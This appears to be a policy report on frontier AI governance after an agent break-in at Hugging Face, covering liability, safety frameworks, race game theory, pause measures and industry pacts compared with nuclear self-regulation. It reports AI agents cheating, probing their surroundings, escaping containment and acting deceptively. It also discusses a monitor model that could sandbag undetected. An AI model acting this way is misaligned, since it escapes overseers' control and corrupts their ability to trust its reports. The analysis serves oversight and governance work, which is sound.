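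On this reading, the remedy is mostly technical. Developers would need better training methods and several layers of containment. They would also need to share incident reports, because no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. The Panel made no recommendations, though it reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might borrow.

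Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reject this framing in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, arguing that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. They say harmful shortcuts were to be expected because the company gave its agents a fixed goal, left them no legitimate way to reach it and enforced its rules weakly. They also object to reading the agents' messages as evidence of human-like motives, because they think this shifts blame from the company to its product. They propose holding the company legally liable for the damage, which would not require people to agree first about the risk of catastrophe.

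OpenAI's account supports both sides. Its reviews found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had increased during training, partly because training sometimes rewarded them. Nobody knows how to prevent that reliably, and CyberScoop reported that OpenAI considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. But OpenAI made an ordinary management mistake when it saw its agents breaking the rules in May and June and restarted the test in July. Tucker and colleagues explain the eight weeks before 19 July better than the Panel does. The September escape fits the Panel's reading better, since OpenAI was by then trying hard to contain its models and one still got out.

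Liability has limits. The Panel noted that courts would struggle to decide what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses could exceed what any one company can pay. Hugging Face's losses were probably small beside the cost of pausing a frontier developer's training, so having to compensate it might not have changed the decision on 27 June. Compensation is also no use after an irreversible disaster. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents and make its managers testify, which the METR investigators had no power to do.

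California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The suit came 118 days after the company disclosed the attack. The warnings in May and June are directly relevant to whether it was foreseeable, and OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its candour may help the state's case, which could lead other developers to publish less. In aviation, US law reduces this problem by keeping the NTSB's conclusions about causes out of lawsuits for damages, but AI has no equivalent body whose conclusions a law could protect.

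### AI models as monitors

Much of OpenAI's new protection depends on AI models watching other AI models. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Unlike people, the monitoring models can work at the agents' speed, but the judging step would then depend on how well and how honestly they do it.

The outside investigators had some trouble using GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the agents' transcripts. METR reports that the model often adopted the agents' point of view. In one case its analysis did not make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

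A model that deliberately did such work badly could be very hard to catch. For example, a hypothetical model might solve 20% of hard security problems when it tries and 10% when it holds back. It fails most of the time either way, so any single failure could be put down to the problem's difficulty. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to compare its results on about 200 problems of the kind they suspected it of neglecting with its results on about 200 similar ones. OpenAI had good warnings before the break-in and misjudged them, but a monitor that secretly did poor work could leave the company with no warnings at all.

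## Company promises to hold back, and who could enforce them

OpenAI paused its training in September 2026 because its managers chose to. Developers try to settle such choices in advance by publishing safety frameworks, which set out which safeguards a model needs as its capabilities grow. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar ones.

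The original idea was that a developer would name a capability that would make a model dangerous, test new models for it, list the safeguards such a model would need, and promise to pause if those safeguards were not ready. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. The matching safeguards include filters on what users ask and what the model answers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around those filters, and protection against theft of the model's weights.

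Anthropic switched these safeguards on in May 2025. When it later rewrote the policy, Anthropic (2026) credited the framework with pushing it to build much better filters, and said the burden was manageable. The tests were less useful. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty about the risk gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

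### What became of Anthropic's promise to stop

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company has revised the policy eight times since.

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
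| October 2024 | A reasoned case that a model is well short of each threshold replaces tests fixed in advance. Full assessments can be six months apart instead of three. |
| March 2025 | Anthropic adds thresholds and drops its promise to define the tests for the next safety level before it needs them. |
| May 2025 | Protection against theft no longer has to cover sophisticated insiders. |
| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites the policy and makes its commitments to delay depend on competitors. |
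| April 2026 (two revisions) | Anthropic notes that it may pause in other cases too. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can now demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers. |
| May 2026 | Anthropic redefines the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. |
| July 2026 | Anthropic narrows the threshold for automated AI research. At least 200 employees, instead of all regular staff, see the full risk reports. |

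Several of these changes had sensible reasons, since a test fixed in 2023 would be little use for assessing a model built in 2026. The trust also gained real powers. But most of the changes gave Anthropic more discretion. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, so the people a promise is meant to restrain can also rewrite it.

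Anthropic justified the February rewrite by arguing that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its influence. The company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

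Anthropic's current policy commits it to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has made a strong case for safety, in which case Anthropic must match their standard. Neither covers a close race against at least one careless rival, which is when a promise to stop would be hardest to keep and probably most valuable.

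This gap may matter soon. Anthropic would consider its automated research threshold crossed if AI progress reached twice its earlier pace, AI plausibly caused much of the increase, and the trend pointed to still faster progress. METR's October estimate put Anthropic close to meeting the first two conditions. Crossing the threshold would lead to stricter outside review, but might not require a delay with rivals only months behind. If Anthropic went ahead mainly because others posed the same danger anyway, its board and the trust would have to approve the risk report.

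People still argue over whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic insider, points out that the company could always revise the policy, but accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself irrevocably. One commenter on the piece replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The rewritten policy also introduced public goals against which Anthropic grades itself, and the company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished one of them, an automated way of finding holes in its filters, almost three months early. It therefore goes too far to conclude, as some outsiders did according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Companies evidently do keep promises that require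 extra work, but keeping a promise to stop would mean giving up their position in the race.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework under which it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that doing so did not meaningfully add to the danger of severe harm. These conditions are reasonable, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If every developer had such a clause, one careless release could lead all the others to loosen their standards.

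### The OpenAI board's five days

A board that can overrule management could, in principle, hold a company to its promises. Few boards have had as much formal power as OpenAI's did in November 2023. A nonprofit controlled the business, and its directors' duty was to its mission of benefiting humanity. Investors had no vote, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion.

On Friday 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It gave the public no examples. Over the weekend Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them stood to profit from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Even Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director who had voted for the dismissal,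 signed the letter. By the following Wednesday Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman and used it. But the company's value lay in employees who could leave and computing power that Microsoft supplied, so the directors risked being left in charge of a company with neither. A law firm later investigated and found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that they had dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because they were concerned about product safety. The episode therefore does not show what would happen if a board stopped a particular model and published its reasons. Employees who rallied behind a popular chief executive might have accepted that decision, especially if they shared the board's concern.

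In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. Investors received ordinary shares in place of their rights to capped profits. To satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI agreed that directors would consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it.

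This stop authority is more specific than anything the 2023 board had, and state officials have an agreement they can try to enforce. But most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the corporation's board, and the restructuring did not change the employees' power to leave.

### The race as a game

In this example, two companies must each decide whether to slow down or race without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell of the table is Company A's payoff, and the second is Company B's.

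| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B slows, company A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. The same payoffs apply to B, so each company does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Verification alone does not solve it in a single round, because a company that knows its rival has slowed still gets more by racing.

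Now suppose that racing may end in a disaster that ruins even the winner, which lowers the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2. If B slows, A now does better by slowing too (3 rather than 2). If B races, A should still race. It is therefore stable for both to slow or for both to race, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will slow with probability p, slowing is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so slowing is better when p is more than one half. Verification is valuable here because it can raise p above one half.

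If a disaster counts as 0, the first game turns into the second once the chance of disaster exceeds 25%, because the expected payoff from racing alone then falls below 3 (three quarters of 4). If a disaster counts as −10, a chance of just over 7% is enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) says that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has repeatedly put the chance of catastrophe at 15–25%. Someone who accepts that range could be in either game, depending on how bad they think the catastrophe would be.

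The same commenter argues that a worried company might race anyway if it expects things to go well 80% of the time when it leads but only 60% of the time when a rival does, because stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. The arithmetic is right, but several companies can each believe they are the most careful, and at most one of them can be correct.

Real races also involve more than two companies. If a company has four rivals and each will independently slow with 80% probability, all four slow only 41% of the time, which is below one half. But companies meet again with every new model, so they can punish cheating. Suppose that in the first game each company slows until it sees the other race, and then races in every later round. Slowing is then the better choice if the chance of another round is at least one in three. If cheating takes two rounds to notice, that chance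 has to be at least 58%. Fast verification therefore helps even in this harsher game. Recursive self-improvement makes slowing harder to sustain, because a company that expects the next round to settle the race has little to fear from later punishment.

In Amodei's theory of a "race to the top", one company can change the payoffs by itself. A company with better safety practices attracts staff and customers, and its competitors copy it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice had persuaded them to choose Anthropic. In the second game, raising the payoff for slowing alone from 0 to anything above 1 would make slowing the best choice whatever the rival did. The recruiting advantage may well be enough to justify a practice that takes little effort, such as publishing a risk report, but it is less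 likely to make up for releasing a better model months late.

### The United States and China

A government can change the incentives of competing companies in its country by imposing the same rule on all of them, but no authority can do that for the United States and China. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Amodei wants to slow down without losing America's lead and considers the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely. By his estimate, that lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a long American slowdown would use it up.

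A leader who thinks falling behind would be worse than a substantial risk of disaster will race even if the rival is known to have slowed. If the leaders of the United States and China both fear disaster more, they need a way to check whether the other has slowed. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Those inspectors could count missiles. Large data centres are also hard to hide, but inspectors would need to know what was running on the chips, because the same chips can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful for sharing warnings but cannot establish whether either country has slowed.

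The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would go much further than Amodei. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes that the United States first pause AI research, to gain time and show China it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". They disagree largely about how long safety research will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland expects to need many years, far longer than any American lead.

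### The call to slow down

In 2023, Amodei saw little point in a slowdown because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September 2026 as the first of two essays on the subject, gave two reasons for a change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

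The essay set out three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second needs government help because some agreements between competitors to slow down could break competition law.

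Rivals responded favorably. Altman agreed and made the same first commitment, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but wanted to work out the details. Six days before the essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for "extreme caution" and promised to withhold further scaling when necessary, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Sounds the Alarm on AI* (2026). OpenAI had released its most capable model only days earlier. In either version of the game, a company gives up very little by agreeing in public, and the only immediate step required was to let evaluators in. A White House accord later endorsed similar steps.

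Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to go public. A leading company has an interest in preserving the current ranking, but it also gives up the most by slowing, so its position in the race tells us little about its sincerity.

### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

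Less than two weeks after its stock-market debut, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Protecting the weights also matters in the race with China, since slowing down achieves little if a rival can steal them.

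Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models until its safeguards caught up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future ones. Amodei, its CEO, wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days.

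Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time these measures would gain.

| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
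| 60–90-day wait, applied to every improvement | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait, applied to every improvement | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

The first figure, 2–3 days, is how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, not how much later Anthropic would finish its next model. It is much shorter than the six-week delay because research continues in the meantime, so the run that starts in January can use better methods and should recover most of the lost time. A wait before internal use would delay dangerous capabilities longer because it applies to every new model and keeps those models from speeding up research during the wait. Lifland thinks 2–3 days is a slight underestimate, and all the figures are medians of very wide ranges.

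The estimate also leaves out the direct purpose of the delay. If Anthropic makes its weights much harder to steal in those six weeks, the delay was worthwhile even if it postpones dangerous AI by only a weekend. But the time gained is still far less than the year or two Amodei hoped for. On Lifland's figures, even the proposed 60–90-day wait would gain less than half a year.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished training one set of models and was using its computers for the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose a fake pause. Readers cannot tell from Amodei's essay whether the pause was real, although evaluators inside the company might be able to. But Anthropic did make other sacrifices alongside the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had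 moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to cost the company much, or they valued the extra security. Many things move a share price in one morning, but the rise is some evidence against the claim that investors will punish any company that slows down. They might react differently to a year-long pause.

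Amodei hopes to make these measures more formal over time. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current, so for now the measures depend on the company keeping its word. In his essay, Amodei also asked for a law that would let the government block releases and internal training.

### Staff who leave and models that stay

Employees can enforce a promise by refusing to work for a company that breaks it, and the 2023 crisis at OpenAI showed how powerful they can be when they act together. They have mostly acted individually on safety. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke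 with Anthropic in the following months, and that Coxon spoke at a protest of more than 100 people outside the company's offices on the day its shares began trading.

Some of those who stay are just as worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests the company's alignment methods, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed and others wanted training to stop. "Many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the staff, but these people have seen models that outsiders have not.

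The report is alarming, but it also means that both companies were holding back models far more powerful than the ones they sold. OpenAI had done this before. It kept the full version of GPT-2 from the public for most of 2019 because it feared misuse, and it spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. More recently, it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. These cases show that competitive pressure does not always override caution, at least in decisions about releases.

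Withholding a model from the public does not stop a company from using it. Axios reported that staff were debating whether future frontier models should be for internal use only, and Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly running on an unreleased model. Internal models can also speed up the research that produces their successors, so a company could stop releasing models and still race. Of the measures Anthropic announced on 30 November, only the 14-day wait restricts that use, and the company can end the experiment at any time.

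## Voluntary industry pacts in nuclear power and AI

A company can drop a promise it made alone whenever it likes, but one shared with competitors may last longer because they have a reason to notice if someone breaks it. Much self-regulation, in which an industry sets and enforces its own rules, deserves its poor reputation. But the companies that run America's nuclear power stations have made it work for decades, so their record is a useful standard for judging the pacts AI companies have signed since 2023.

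### The nuclear operators' institute

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of a reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the reactor never ran again. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, where the operators made the same mistake but corrected it in time. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had urged the company to send out new instructions, but Three Mile Island never received them.

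That December the country's nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argues that it worked because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against every nuclear plant in the country. About 70 reactors were running, so if all were equally risky, a company that made its one reactor perfectly safe would have removed only about a seventieth of the threat to its business. American law also makes the owners of all the other reactors contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the operator's own insurance, by now more than $150 million per reactor.

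About every two years, a team from the institute, including engineers on loan from other companies, spends roughly two weeks at each plant. The team watches crews at work, compares what it sees with a common standard and grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. The institute's president then shows the grades to a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face people whose own plants it puts at risk. Grades also affect a company's premiums at the industry's mutual insurer, which accepts only members of the institute. Federal rules require plants to carry property insurance, so a company that left the institute might struggle to stay open.

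The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can close a plant, and the institute has needed that threat to make peer pressure work. For years it pressed the owner of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, to improve, with little success. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. The institute's president then told the owner that its recovery plan was inadequate, and within months its two top executives, including the chief executive, had left under this pressure.

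In 1980 the typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, or roughly a year. A reactor's protection system triggers these shutdowns when it detects something wrong. By 1990 the figure was between one and two, and since the early 2000s it has usually been zero. The institute was not the only cause, since the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979 and companies earned more from reactors that kept running. Every operator joined the institute, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Still, Rees makes a good case that the institute contributed a lot to the improvement.

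### Secrecy and other objections

The public cannot read the institute's inspection reports, and people living near a nuclear plant cannot find out its grade. The institute argues that people speak more freely to inspectors when their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. NASA removes pilots' names from its safety reports for the same reason, but it still publishes what the pilots wrote. A campaign group sued the NRC to obtain some of the institute's reports on safety incidents, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could keep such voluntarily supplied documents secret.

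Self-regulation can also take the place of law. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to set requirements for training plant workers. The NRC endorsed the institute's voluntary programme instead, until an appeals court ruled in 1990 that this was not enough. Peer inspectors can also miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The acid had been leaking for years, and neither the institute's inspectors nor the NRC's had caught it.

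The chemical industry's experience shows the risk of adopting a code of conduct without enforcing it. After a leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a code called Responsible Care. For years it had neither outside inspections nor real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. Membership may have attracted companies that cared more about improving their reputation than about reducing pollution.

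### The AI pacts of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on what their models could do, but nobody was assigned to check whether they complied.

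Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, eventually assessed from the outside whether companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They collected what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and awarded a point only if those documents showed that the company had met the indicator. Two researchers scored every case separately, then settled their disagreements with the rest of the team.

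| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was 53%, but scores differed widely between commitments. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The average for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound was 92%, partly because companies with no models that generate them got the points automatically.

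A company with a low score may still have kept its word. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft in detail. The wording was also so loose that the two scorers at first agreed on only 76% of cases, compared with about half if they had guessed at random. Meta's work with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

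It is even harder to tell whether the pact changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the second group 45%, though both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the high-scoring companies may have promised what they would have done anyway.

The second pact was more demanding. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The frameworks were to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below them. Four more companies joined later. By March 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks. Having a deadline and a document that anyone could check for evidently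 helped, but the companies set their own thresholds and could change them, as Anthropic has done.

Neither pact set out how to respond to a suspected breach. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* points out that Google had promised to report publicly, but in March 2025 made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Google published a card some weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them, and no one had the authority to settle the dispute.

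### The accord of September 2026

The latest American pact followed the break-in at Hugging Face and the calls to slow down. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed what *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 pact, did not sign this one.

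Each signatory made four commitments:

- to adopt internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment
- to give an internal team enough power to keep models from getting into systems they should not enter
- to have outsiders assess those controls
- to have an independent committee of its board review the results

Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. He also said it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because of their complexity. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start that the whole industry could agree on.

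A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force's first "action" followed an incident in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. By mid-October, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports, the task force had told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". However, the accord gives the task force no penalty to impose.

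At first the accord also had no dates. The task force and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to check that its models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical controls, and others for cybersecurity and biosecurity |
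| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for its controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The word "aim" comes from the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. On 6 December the pledges were still voluntary and the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The controls are supposed to cover "critical areas", but nobody has defined those areas (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

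The dates improve on 2023, because anyone will be able to ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future pacts be precise, fit each company's business and allow the public to verify compliance. The accord partly meets the first recommendation. But its terms are the same for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as for OpenAI, and the December timetable does not require anyone to publish what the auditors find.

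### How the accord compares with the nuclear institute

| Feature | Nuclear operators' institute | The 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Every American nuclear operator | Six companies |
| Standard | One detailed standard for all plants | Each company's internal standards, due in January |
| Inspectors | The institute's staff and engineers from other operators | An auditor that each company hires |
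| Who learns the result | The chief executives of the whole industry | The company's own board committee |
| Cost of a bad result | Higher insurance premiums and pressure from peers | None specified |
| Regulator behind it | The NRC, which can close a plant | No federal agency with comparable power over AI models |

The accord has inspections and involves senior people, but it lacks most of what gave the institute's inspections their force. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, which may limit the auditor's independence, a problem that banks and factories have faced for much longer. Even an honest auditor could do little for the other five signatories under this arrangement. If OpenAI's auditor found something alarming, Google might not hear about it, whereas the head of a nuclear company learns which other plants are badly run.

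An accident at one AI company can also hurt the others to some extent. After the Hugging Face break-in, people asked what all the developers' agents might be doing, and a much worse accident could lead to restrictions on everyone. But in the 1980s most American electricity companies were local monopolies, so a company gained no customers when another's reactor shut down, and it lost almost nothing by sharing safety lessons. An AI company's customers can move to a rival in an afternoon. A developer may therefore benefit from another's small failures, even though a large one would hurt them both, and it has more reason than the electricity companies had to keep safety lessons to itself.

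The institute also had time that AI companies may not have. Most of the fall in shutdowns happened over about ten years, during which reactors hardly changed. The accord's first board reviews are due 124 days after the signing. At METR's fastest measured rate, AI's time horizon would grow about 2.6-fold over those 124 days.

A planned industry body could supply some of the missing features. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring one modelled on the regulator that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should fulfil their voluntary promises and accredit auditors, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*,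 a Chinese-language account of reporting by The Information. A single standard and a list of approved auditors would bring AI much closer to the nuclear model.

But unlike the planned AI body, the brokers' regulator can fine or expel its members, and a federal agency supervises it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes the AI version as going ahead without government oversight, with a launch hoped for by early 2027. 李 reports that the White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private body, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, objected. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry worry that the founders would write standards that keep smaller competitors out, the kind of regulation Stigler expected companies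 to seek.

### Whether a voluntary pact helps or gets in the way

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, broadly welcomed the accord. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Speed is probably the best argument for a voluntary pact. The six companies signed theirs 70 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, whereas the nuclear industry took almost nine months to found its institute and Congress has yet to pass a comparable law on AI. BBB National Programs' *Cross-Border Industry Self-Regulation* also claims that self-regulation can respond to new problems faster than legislation, though its publisher's business is running such programmes. Signing a pact is also easier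 than carrying it out, and the companies gave themselves three more months just to hire auditors.

Flexibility matters too, because nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier model. Six companies trying six methods could learn more than they would under a law that fixed one method in 2026, provided that they compare results. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes a normal sequence in which companies work out how to keep their promises, the methods that work become standard practice, and legislators make them compulsory if too few companies follow them. The accord also has a little force beyond its text, because courts can use standard practice to decide whether a company was negligent. If five companies hire auditors and the sixth does not, the sixth will have a harder time defending itself after an accident.

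Writers at the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, had argued against relying on such pacts before this one existed. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* warned in 2024 that without enforceable standards that apply to all companies, some would cut corners in a "race to the bottom" and leave society with the consequences. In July, Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, called for legislation that would also give a voice to civil society and to the people AI affects, none of whom signed the September accord. Just before the signing, Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that companies cannot be left to decide for themselves what serves the public interest.

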